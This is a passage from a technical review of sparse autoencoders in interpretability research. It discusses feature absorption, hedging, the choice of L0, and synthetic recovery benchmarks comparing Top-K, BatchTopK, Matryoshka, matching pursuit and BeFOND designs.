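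The clusters also appeared to form a hierarchy, with the outer clusters as special cases of the inner ones, even though none of the labels is a subcategory of another. The descriptions of clusters near the centre covered 92–95% of their neighbours further out, while the descriptions of the outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their neighbours further in.

The shape of a ReLU region can explain at least part of this. If a latent with a negative bias is active at some point, its score keeps rising as one moves directly away from the origin, so it stays active, but it may switch off as one moves toward the origin. If distance from the origin represents the strength of a feature, strong examples of the feature will look like a subcategory of weak ones. Anyone who finds such a hierarchy in a real autoencoder should check for this effect before concluding that the model has nested features.

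The lattice also helps predict which concepts the latents will match badly. The more of another concept a concept's description contained, the lower its best F1 tended to be, with a rank correlation of about −0.74 for both gates. Zhang and colleagues then named the group selected for each concept after the concept it matched best. The name was wrong for 83% of ReLU groups and 80% of Top-K groups when the original concept's description contained another whole concept, but for only 2.5% and 4.8% when the original concept lay inside another's description and contained none itself.

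### Image and text embeddings

To see whether the pattern holds in more than two dimensions, Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on two sets of embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for an image or a text. One set came from the image model DINOv3, applied to the ten classes of the Imagenette dataset. The other represented sentences from Yelp reviews, labeled with the review's rating of one to five stars. Groups could have up to 20 latents.

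Of the 15 concepts, 13 got their best ReLU score from a group of latents. For example, in dictionaries 16 times as wide as the input, five latents raised F1 for the tench, a freshwater fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star sentences from Yelp reviews, three latents raised it from 0.541 to only 0.590. Some of the Yelp errors may be due to the labels, because each sentence gets the rating of its whole review, even if the sentence is about the parking.

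When Zhang and colleagues compared both gates, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best overall score from a single Top-K latent, as one would expect if competing latents provide useful boundaries. The caveats from the two-dimensional experiments still apply, because the encoders again differed and there were somewhat more Top-K autoencoders to choose from (77 against 63 for Imagenette, and 78 against 63 for Yelp).

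The best group size depended strongly on L0. In very sparse autoencoders, adding latents usually lowered F1, because each latent covered a different part of the concept and few inputs activated them all. In dense autoencoders, the latents were broad, so many were needed to exclude the other classes. At a given width, the rank correlation between L0 and the best group size averaged 0.76 to 0.82. A claim that a concept "needs" several latents therefore has to include the L0 used.

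Even the best groups missed information that was easy to read from the embeddings. On Imagenette, a linear classifier scored about 0.998 on its own training data, compared with 0.897 for the best Top-K groups and 0.752 for the best ReLU groups. The classifier had a big advantage because it used the labels to place its boundary, and the autoencoders never saw them.

A last test trained the autoencoders without any tench images. When those images were included, a single Top-K latent had matched the class with an F1 of 0.98. After their removal, the best Top-K group still scored 0.80, and the best ReLU score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Latents learned from other classes could therefore pick out much of a class that the autoencoder had never seen, so a good group score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the concept itself. However, the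 tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear classifier, and scores for other classes might fall further.

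## Experiments with correlated and nested features

Features in language often appear together, and some appear only when a more general feature is present. Researchers have built these dependencies into synthetic data. The inputs are usually sums of known feature directions, so researchers can compare the directions the autoencoder learns with the true ones.

### Why independent features are the easy case

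Suppose latent 1 represents feature 1, but no active latent represents feature 2, either because the dictionary has no latent for it or because that latent ranked too low to be active. The decoder can then reconstruct feature 2 only through latent 1 and the constant offset c. If the features are independent, latent 1 carries no information about feature 2, so the best guess is feature 2's average value. The offset c can supply that average, so latent 1 can keep the correct direction for feature 1.

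Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one latent on data with two orthogonal features. The features were active with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, and each had value 1 when active. The latent learned the first feature's direction, and the offset learned the second feature's direction, scaled by 0.2, the second feature's average value.

If the features are dependent, the best guess for feature 2 changes with latent 1. The decoder can make that better guess by adding some of feature 2's direction to latent 1:

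best direction = w₁ + (P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)) w₂,

where P(2 | 1) is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present. The table works this out for two orthogonal features that each have value 1 on 40% of inputs. Latent 1 reads feature 1 perfectly, and the offset takes its best value in each case.

| Relation | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Best direction of latent 1 | Error with the true direction | Error with the best direction |
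|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.4 | 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| positively correlated | 0.7 | 0.2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.6 | (1, −0.5) | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In both correlated cases, the wrong direction cuts the squared error by a quarter. The features don't overlap in this example, so the mixing comes entirely from the correlation and the missing latent.

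### Setting L0 too low

A low k creates this situation even when the dictionary is wide enough, because rank interference turns off latents whose features are present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect with five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an input had two active features on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other.

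A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the other four latents each gained a positive component of the shared feature but no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, the added components were negative too. Negative correlations are very common in language. They give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

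A larger version had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. The autoencoder learned the true features at an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them at 18. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder with the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoder explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although its latents barely resembled the features. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and in this range the correct dictionary would score worse than an incorrect one. On the much larger SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly found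 that stronger correlations raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1 in probing tests.

If L0 starts too low, correcting it later in training may not repair the damage. In one autoencoder, L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11, but many latents were still incorrect at the end. In another, L0 started at 20 and came down to 11, and the autoencoder learned the correct features. Starting too high therefore seems safer than starting too low.

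### Detecting a wrong L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing the true features. If a latent's direction contains only its own feature, its dot product with most inputs should be close to zero. Mixing in pieces of other features will make the dot product larger on inputs that contain any of them.

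Their test subtracts the offset c from each activation in a batch of b inputs and takes the dot product with every decoder direction. It then sorts these values from highest to lowest and selects the one at position n × b. With 500 inputs, 50 latents and n = 12, that is the 6,000th of 25,000 values. The number n must be larger than any plausible L0, so that in a good dictionary this position falls among latents whose features are absent. One trains autoencoders at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest result.

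In the 50-feature data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18, although the curve was fairly flat just above 11. The average absolute cosine between decoder directions was also lowest at 11.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, while one of the Gemma curves had a long, shallow stretch. In both models, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks, which predict a label from a few latents, peaked near an L0 of 200. Most of the open autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most are too sparse.

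The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 harms these autoencoders, but weaker evidence that 200 is the correct L0. The synthetic features were orthogonal, whereas features in superposition have non-zero dot products with many inputs even when the dictionary is perfect. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed purer than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

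### Dictionaries that are too narrow

When a dictionary has too few latents, Chanin and colleagues call the resulting mixture feature hedging. They changed the dependence between the two features in their one-latent experiment and got the results that the formula above predicts:

| P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
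| 0.2 | 0.1 | feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the L1 penalty was low |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the first row, feature 2 is nested, meaning it appears only with feature 1. The formula predicts a ratio of 0.2 for a latent that responds only to feature 1, but in the experiment the encoder also responded to feature 2. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and the offset is zero, the loss is lowest at a ratio of 0.24, which matches the reported ratio of a quarter.

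A stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing only in the second row. In that case, a positive component of feature 2 makes the latent active when feature 2 appears alone, which increases the penalty. The penalty doesn't help in the other cases because a nested feature never appears alone and a negative component doesn't cause extra activity. Adding a second latent prevented mixing for both kinds of correlation, which shows that the missing latent caused the mixing.

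To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it, along with a copy that had no added latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers measured how much the old directions changed along the new ones, minus the change along random directions. This difference was much larger in dictionaries of up to about 4,000 latents than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

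In one case, a single new latent learned to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. The example fits the theory well, but without knowing the model's true features, we can't rule out that the old latent was correct and the extra training made it worse.

### How sparsity rewards absorption

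Nested features also cause trouble when each one has its own latent. In the earlier example with dogs and labradors, an L1 penalty favoured a labrador latent that also contained the dog direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show how the encoder and decoder change together to produce this result. Their example uses a parent feature, "starts with S", and a child feature, the word "short". The two directions w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

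- The parent latent's encoder is w₁ − δw₂, and its decoder is w₁.
- The child latent's encoder is w₂, and its decoder is w₂ + δw₁.

For a word such as "snake", which has only the parent feature, the parent latent is 1 and the child latent is 0. For "short", the parent latent is 1 − δ and the child latent is 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂, so reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average total activity is

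p_both (2 − δ) + p_parent,

where p_both is the share of inputs with both features and p_parent is the share with the parent alone. Increasing δ therefore always lowers the penalty. If the shares are 5% and 20%, full absorption reduces the total from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as δ increases, which slightly overstates the benefit of absorption. When all decoder directions have length 1, the total for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for labradors, rather than to 1. The conclusion still holds because absorption still lowers the total.

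*A is for Absorption* confirmed the effect with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one became the child of another, those two latents showed absorption and the other two stayed correct. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiments, gives examples of the activations:

| Data and penalty | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
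|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict nesting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.42 |
| strict nesting, parent's strength varies | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| same | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.37 |
| child appears without parent 5% of the time, low penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| same, penalty four times as high | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| same, penalty four times as high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The child latent's direction contains the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce every combination when the parent's strength varies. The parent latent adds the missing amount when the parent feature is strong and is inactive when the feature is weak. The post calls this partial absorption. If used as a detector, the parent latent would respond weakly or not at all in these cases, although the parent feature is clearly present.

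The last row shows that the sparsity penalty can also outweigh accuracy. The child is present alone, but its latent points roughly halfway between the two features, so the decoder returns about half of each. Training converged on this direction despite the error on rare inputs because it makes the code sparser on common ones.

Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues used 12 features with k = 2. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. An average of 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 features were therefore active, so k was slightly too low. The experiment doesn't show that absorption would occur at the correct L0, where a dictionary with the true directions could reconstruct the inputs without absorption. With real models, though, k is probably usually too low anyway.

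*HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound for when Top-K autoencoders absorb a parent feature. It reports that the bound predicted the affected regions in a synthetic sweep of 507 entries, which included correlated siblings, deep hierarchies and different sparsity levels.

Absorption and hedging both mix related features, but they respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
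| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Latents for the two features | both exist | one is missing |
| Effect on the parent latent | encoder subtracts the child | encoder and decoder both add the child |
| Wider dictionary | makes it worse | makes it better |

Absorption needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, so one proposed remedy is to make them share directions. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, this restored the true features, even for ten features in nine dimensions. Sharing directions can't prevent hedging, which changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

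A second remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which must reconstruct the input from the first few latents alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on. If a general latent in the first group fails to fire when one of its child features is present, that group's reconstruction error rises. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this design completely avoided absorption in a toy model. Chanin and colleagues point out that the first group is a narrow dictionary, so it is subject to hedging. In their toy model with one parent and three equally common children, absorption and hedging nearly cancelled when the first group's loss had a weight of 0.25. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

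### A phase diagram without recovery

These experiments used few features and mostly orthogonal directions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested nested features in much heavier superposition, following a protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. Plascencia aimed to map where an autoencoder recovers the true features and where it merges parent features with their children.

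The generator gives each of 256 features a random direction in 64 dimensions and groups the features into 128 pairs. A fraction γ of the pairs is nested, meaning that one feature, the child, can be active only when the other, its parent, is active. Ordinary features are active on 1 in 32 inputs, and child features on 1 in 1,024. Active features have values between 1 and 2. The grid has 165 settings, which combine 11 values of γ from 0 to 1, five L1 penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01, and dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 latents.

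Recovery requires a separate latent for every feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its feature. A merge requires a latent that is almost exactly a combination of two features and isn't too close to either one.

Plascencia ran the exact protocol on ten settings with 20 random starts each. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. A faster version that trained on small batches covered the whole grid, and all 3,300 of its autoencoders gave the same result. Of these, 1,100 had only 128 latents, too few to recover the dictionary, but the other 2,200 had enough.

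The table shows four of the ten settings. The best cosine is the highest cosine between a feature and any latent, and the last column compares the fraction of latents active with the fraction of true features active.

| γ | Penalty | Width | Features matched | Median best cosine | Density relative to the true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 19 times |
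| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 28 times |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 10 times |

Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Reconstruction is almost perfect, but very few latents match a feature and far too many are active. With 256 latents and no nesting, about 123 were active on a typical input. This count includes even tiny activations, so it may overstate how many latents matter. As with the dense codes discussed earlier, accurate reconstruction is easy when more latents are active than the layer has dimensions.

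Doubling the number of updates at the best setting for 256 latents raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Width mattered more than extra training, but the highest share of matched features in the full grid was 4.6%. Nesting made little difference, though its effect is hard to isolate because raising γ also makes the child features rarer.

The failure at γ = 0 shows that recovery can be hard even when features are independent. An average of eight features are active in 64 dimensions, which gives the cross-talk a standard deviation of about 0.54 by the method used earlier for Top-K. About eight inactive features would typically score above 1, the value of the weakest active ones. An encoder that reads features in a single step would do poorly here even with the correct directions. Chen and colleagues recovered nearly all features in synthetic data with three active in 128 dimensions,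 where cross-talk was much weaker.

Plascencia therefore distinguishes the features that could be recovered in principle from those that training recovers in practice. Theoretical work suggests that sparse coding can recover features in superposition when it finds the best code for each input. These autoencoders instead used one fixed encoder and learned from a finite sample. The experiment doesn't show whether the failure came from the fixed encoder, the finite sample, or training that missed a better solution to its own objective.

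The result covers one set of random directions and the basic ReLU design, without the usual methods for reviving dead latents. The penalties were also weak, with even the strongest lowering the activation of an isolated latent by only 0.01, compared with feature values of 1 to 2. The diagram doesn't show how Top-K or a much stronger penalty would perform on the same data.

### When overlap helps

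Correlation has so far been a problem for the autoencoder recovering the features, but it can help the network that stores them. Suppose two words always occur together, with feature values f₁ and f₂ that are always equal, and a network stores both in one dimension with weights of 0.71. The network's output for the first word is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, which equals f₁ even though half of it is cross-talk from f₂.

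Prieto and colleagues studied this effect with real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each input f records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A small autoencoder compresses f to m numbers and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), as in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues. This autoencoder stands in for the model being studied, so the words are the known features and the columns of W are their directions.

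Prieto and colleagues show mathematically that if the word values, measured from their averages, vary along at most m independent directions, the best linear network reconstructs them perfectly. Cross-talk is useful in this case because it adds (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ to feature i, which is the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out. The network also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its feature directions add up to m, whereas they would add up to the number of features if every direction had length 1. They therefore expected this arrangement when m is small or when training uses weight decay, which penalises large weights.

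Real text only roughly meets the condition, so the network combines useful cross-talk with filtering. "Christmas" on its own gives a reading of only 0.2. Related words such as "December" raise it, and cross-talk improved the reading in 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas". When the related words appear without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU keep the reading at zero. However, the reading is too low when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was above 0.5 in ordinary text but close to zero when each word appeared alone.

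This arrangement also places the directions for the twelve months in a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the circle follows calendar order, with seasonal words near the matching months. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. At m = 200, words also clustered by topic, such as sports or names. The clusters weakened at m = 800 and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

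The change was clearer with twelve artificial features that had circular correlations. The ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as earlier work had found for independent features, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

Features can form a neat shape even when the network stores them inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters, because the network placed them along directions they shared with related words. Circles can also arise without any correlation. A network trained on modular addition learned sines and cosines because the calculation uses them.

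When features are correlated, cross-talk tends to raise the scores of features that are likely to be present. These results undermine the assumption, used in the earlier estimates of ranking errors, that overlaps are random and cross-talk is equally likely to raise or lower a score. The higher scores help when those features are present, but produce systematic false positives when the context is typical and the feature is missing. The harm from interference therefore depends on which features are active together as well as on the angle between them.

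The experiments don't establish how common useful overlap is in large language models, which do much more than compress lists of words. A small two-layer language-style network showed the same clusters and circle of months, though its task was to report which words had already appeared. If large models store related features this way, two similar decoder directions could arise because the model's own features overlap or because the autoencoder has mixed them. Choosing the L0 with the smallest average cosine similarity between latents could then favour a dictionary that separates the features more than the model does.

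## Recovery tests with thousands of known features

In a 2022 interim report from Conjecture, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were the first to test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with known features in superposition. For each true feature, they found the latent with the nearest direction and recorded the cosine similarity between the two. Later tests use thousands of features, some far rarer than others. Their results range from almost no recovery to almost complete recovery, partly because they measure recovery differently.

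### How to score recovery

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other. The dictionary has two latents. Latent 1 points halfway between the features, along (0.71, 0.71, 0), and is active whenever either feature is present. Latent 2 points along (0, 0, 1) and is never active.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| average cosine between a feature and its nearest latent | 0.71 |
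| share of features with a nearest cosine above 0.8 | 0% |
| average cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.35 |
| F1 of latent 1 as a detector of feature 1 | 0.69 |

One-to-one matching pairs features with latents, using each latent at most once, to make the total cosine similarity as high as possible. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity over these pairs, usually ignoring its sign.

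When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, MCC averages over only as many pairs as there are latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents that perfectly matches 4,096 of 16,384 features therefore has an MCC of 1. Averaging each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest latent over all 16,384 features would give about 0.35.

Random directions also score above zero, especially in low-dimensional spaces. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 16 random latents in 8 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of 0.68 with a given feature. The figure is about 0.34 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, and 0.15 for 16,384 latents in 768. So a score of 0.6 could be close to chance in the first case but well above it in the other two.

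A dictionary can have high cosine scores and a low F1, or the reverse, because the cosine scores depend on its decoder directions and F1 depends on when its latents are active.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. That is 32 times as many features as dimensions, while earlier synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many, according to the paper. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, independently of the others, so an input had 20 active features on average. An active feature's strength was usually close to 1. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active per input.

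Top-K autoencoders recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Such good reconstruction without the features is less surprising given that even a random dictionary contains good approximations to most inputs. The best-aligned of 3,200 random directions usually has a cosine of about 0.34 with a given activation, so subtracting that component removes 12% of the squared length. Twenty such steps would remove about 92%, although a single-pass encoder can't choose latents this well.

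Top-K's near-perfect score covers only feature directions, because Korznikov and colleagues did not score whether it identified the active features. Cross-talk from 20 active features in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.45. By the method used earlier to estimate ranking errors, Top-K would assign about 13 of its 20 slots to absent features even if every direction were correct. Other linear readouts would hardly help, since random directions already produce close to the minimum possible cross-talk.

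Training could still find the directions under these conditions. A latent's own feature would be present on about a third of the inputs that activate it, compared with 0.6% of all inputs, and the other features would largely average out. But such a latent would give mostly false alarms if used as a detector.

A second dataset also averaged 20 active features per input, with feature frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

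Those percentages give very rare and common features equal weight. If the recovered features were the most common ones, the top 8% would account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. Top-K's 43% would then include every feature that appears more than about once in 1,100 inputs. That would work well for describing typical activations but poorly for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour.

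### A benchmark with correlated and nested features

Independent features leave out much of what makes language hard. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combine correlation, nesting and unequal frequencies at a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The generator builds each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and turns a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's frequency. The base frequencies fall from 40% to 0.05% following a power law.
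2. It applies a hierarchy of 128 trees that together contain 10,880 features. A child feature turns off if its parent is off, and at most one child of the same parent stays on.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, with an average between 4 and 5 and usually little variation. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant offset.

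An average activation contains 34 features. The feature directions are nearly random, and a feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature averages 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The test covered five autoencoder designs, each trained with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit, a design that picks its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly and fell between those two designs, while the standard L1 design did poorly.

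Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, and no value of L0 brought any design close to perfect detection. Supervised linear classifiers trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that linear readouts can detect these features well and that the autoencoders failed to learn such readouts.

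When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread of feature strengths, MCC, the score for directions, rose for every design, and F1, the score for detection, fell. They suggest that the variation makes the directions stand out more but makes weak activations hard to tell from cross-talk.

### Why Matryoshka dictionaries recover more and reconstruct less

The Matryoshka autoencoders in SynthSAEBench had to reconstruct each activation four times, from the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. This discourages absorption. For example, if the first group contains only the dog latent (1, 0), its squared error on a labrador with activation (1, 1) is 1 when the latent is active and 2 when it is inactive.

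The full reconstruction gets worse because the early groups restrict the latents. A narrow dictionary reconstructs better when it mixes correlated features, so a design that prevents some of this mixing loses part of that improvement. The small first group also causes hedging, but on this benchmark the protection against absorption seems to matter more.

The advantage depends on keeping latents alive. At low L0, many Matryoshka latents almost never activated, and recovery dropped. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the full dictionary. This works poorly for the early latents, because their own group leaves a much larger error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each group its own version of the loss, which reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

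### Matching pursuit and superposition noise

A matching-pursuit autoencoder selects latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. At each of k steps, it finds the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with what remains of the activation, then subtracts that component. This avoids some errors of ordinary Top-K, because a subtracted feature no longer adds cross-talk to the other scores.

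The weakness is that every step must choose a latent, even after the clear features are gone. The remainder then consists of features without latents and errors from earlier steps, and the search picks whichever latent happens to align best with it. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 1.7% of a random remainder's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256 dimensions, so chance matches remove more of the remainder as superposition increases.

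Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the layer from 256 to 1,536 dimensions. As expected, with fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less variance. They conclude that more expressive encoders can overfit superposition noise, which may be why the simple linear encoder is hard to beat.

Later results on the same data suggest a milder conclusion. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin, retrained the same designs in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (2026). Going from 768 to 256 dimensions lowered the MCC of matching pursuit only from 0.71 to 0.68, while BatchTopK fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and Matryoshka from 0.76 to 0.51. Matching pursuit's reconstruction is a misleading guide to its quality, but its directions held up better under heavy superposition than those of the other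 two designs.

### A latent for every feature

The ranking changed even more when Vafaii and colleagues gave the dictionary 16,384 latents, one for each feature. The table shows averages over three training runs in 768 dimensions. BeFOND is their own design. The last two columns are for the wider dictionary. Rare features are the least common quarter of the features.

| Design | MCC, 4,096 latents | MCC, 16,384 latents | F1 on rare features | Dead latents |
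|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Matching pursuit scored below BatchTopK with the narrow dictionary, but far above it when every feature had a latent. A plausible reason is that most features have no latent in the narrow dictionary, so they stay in the remainder and later steps fit them with the wrong latents. When every feature has a latent, much less is left in the remainder to fit wrongly.

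The wide dictionary could have found more features than the narrow one despite its lower MCCs. If each pair were either a perfect match or a chance match with a cosine of 0.15, Matryoshka's MCC of 0.76 in the narrow dictionary would correspond to about 2,900 features found, and its 0.58 in the wide one to about 8,300. These counts are only illustrative, because many real matches are partial.

Dead latents explain a lot of the poor performance at full width. Half of the JumpReLU latents and almost a third of the Matryoshka latents were never active on a million test inputs. Vafaii and colleagues also tried training methods that revive or prevent dead latents, along with different sparsity targets and learning-rate schedules. MCC rose to 0.81 for BatchTopK, 0.86 for JumpReLU and 0.84 for Matryoshka, and each had about 500 dead latents or fewer. These are single runs that changed several things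 at once, but they show that a design's low score can come mostly from its training.

### Does a hard limit explain Top-K's lead?

Korznikov and colleagues think Top-K succeeded on their data because its hard limit on the number of active latents per input leaves training less room to find alternative representations. They didn't test this explanation, but other results are relevant to it.

Looser designs reconstructed the data less well than Top-K on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that they weren't using their freedom to find a different code that fits equally well. With k = 20, Korznikov and colleagues found that Top-K explained 90% of the variance and had an average nearest cosine of 0.64, while BatchTopK explained 80% and had a cosine of 0.32. With k = 100, the figures were 95% and 0.83 for Top-K, and 89% and 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK allows the same total number of active latents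 as Top-K and can distribute them more freely across inputs, so its training probably stopped at a solution that was poor even by its own training objective. If the hard limit helps, it seems to do so by making good solutions easier to reach.

The limit must also be tight. Bal trained L1 and Top-K autoencoders with 128 latents on a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the other ten. On a typical input, about one of the 22 was active. The table shows the share of those 22 features that matched a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

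| Latents active, L1 and Top-K | L1 | Top-K |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 and 4.0 | 77% | 100% |
| 7.9 and 9.0 | 27% | 23% |
| 10.7 and 12.9 | 23% | 11% |

Top-K did best only in the sparsest comparison. By a rough calculation, 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would meet the same threshold for about 11% of features, so Top-K with k = 13 did no better than chance.

A hard limit per input isn't necessary either. The modified BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes all recovered features well without one, and in the earlier experiment with 50 orthogonal features, BatchTopK learned the true features at the correct L0. The fixed limit doesn't match most inputs in the data on which Top-K did best, since only about 9% of them contain exactly 20 features.

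A direct test would be to train Top-K and BatchTopK on the 3,200-feature data with the same method for reviving latents, and also to start both from the true dictionary to see whether either moves away from it. Without such a test, the hard limit is a reasonable guess about why training went well in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues regard Top-K's lead as an artefact of the simplified data, because on real activations Top-K, like the other designs, scored close to random baselines.

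### Replacing the single-pass encoder

BeFOND lets the latents revise one another's estimates, somewhat like matching pursuit, but without making a final choice at each step. For each latent it keeps a probability that the feature is present. With the prior held fixed and noise of variance 1, the probabilities settle where, for every latent i,

log-odds of i = prior log-odds of i + aᵢ·(h − Σ rⱼaⱼ) − ½‖aᵢ‖².

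The sum is over all other latents, aᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, and rⱼ is the probability that feature j is present. The dot product measures how well latent i accounts for the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain. The last term is a fixed penalty that is larger for latents with larger contributions.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the effect with a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's. A sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's wetness only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05.

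| Probability of the sprinkler | Lawn 2, roof 1.5 | Lawn 2, roof 3 |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 29% | 3% |
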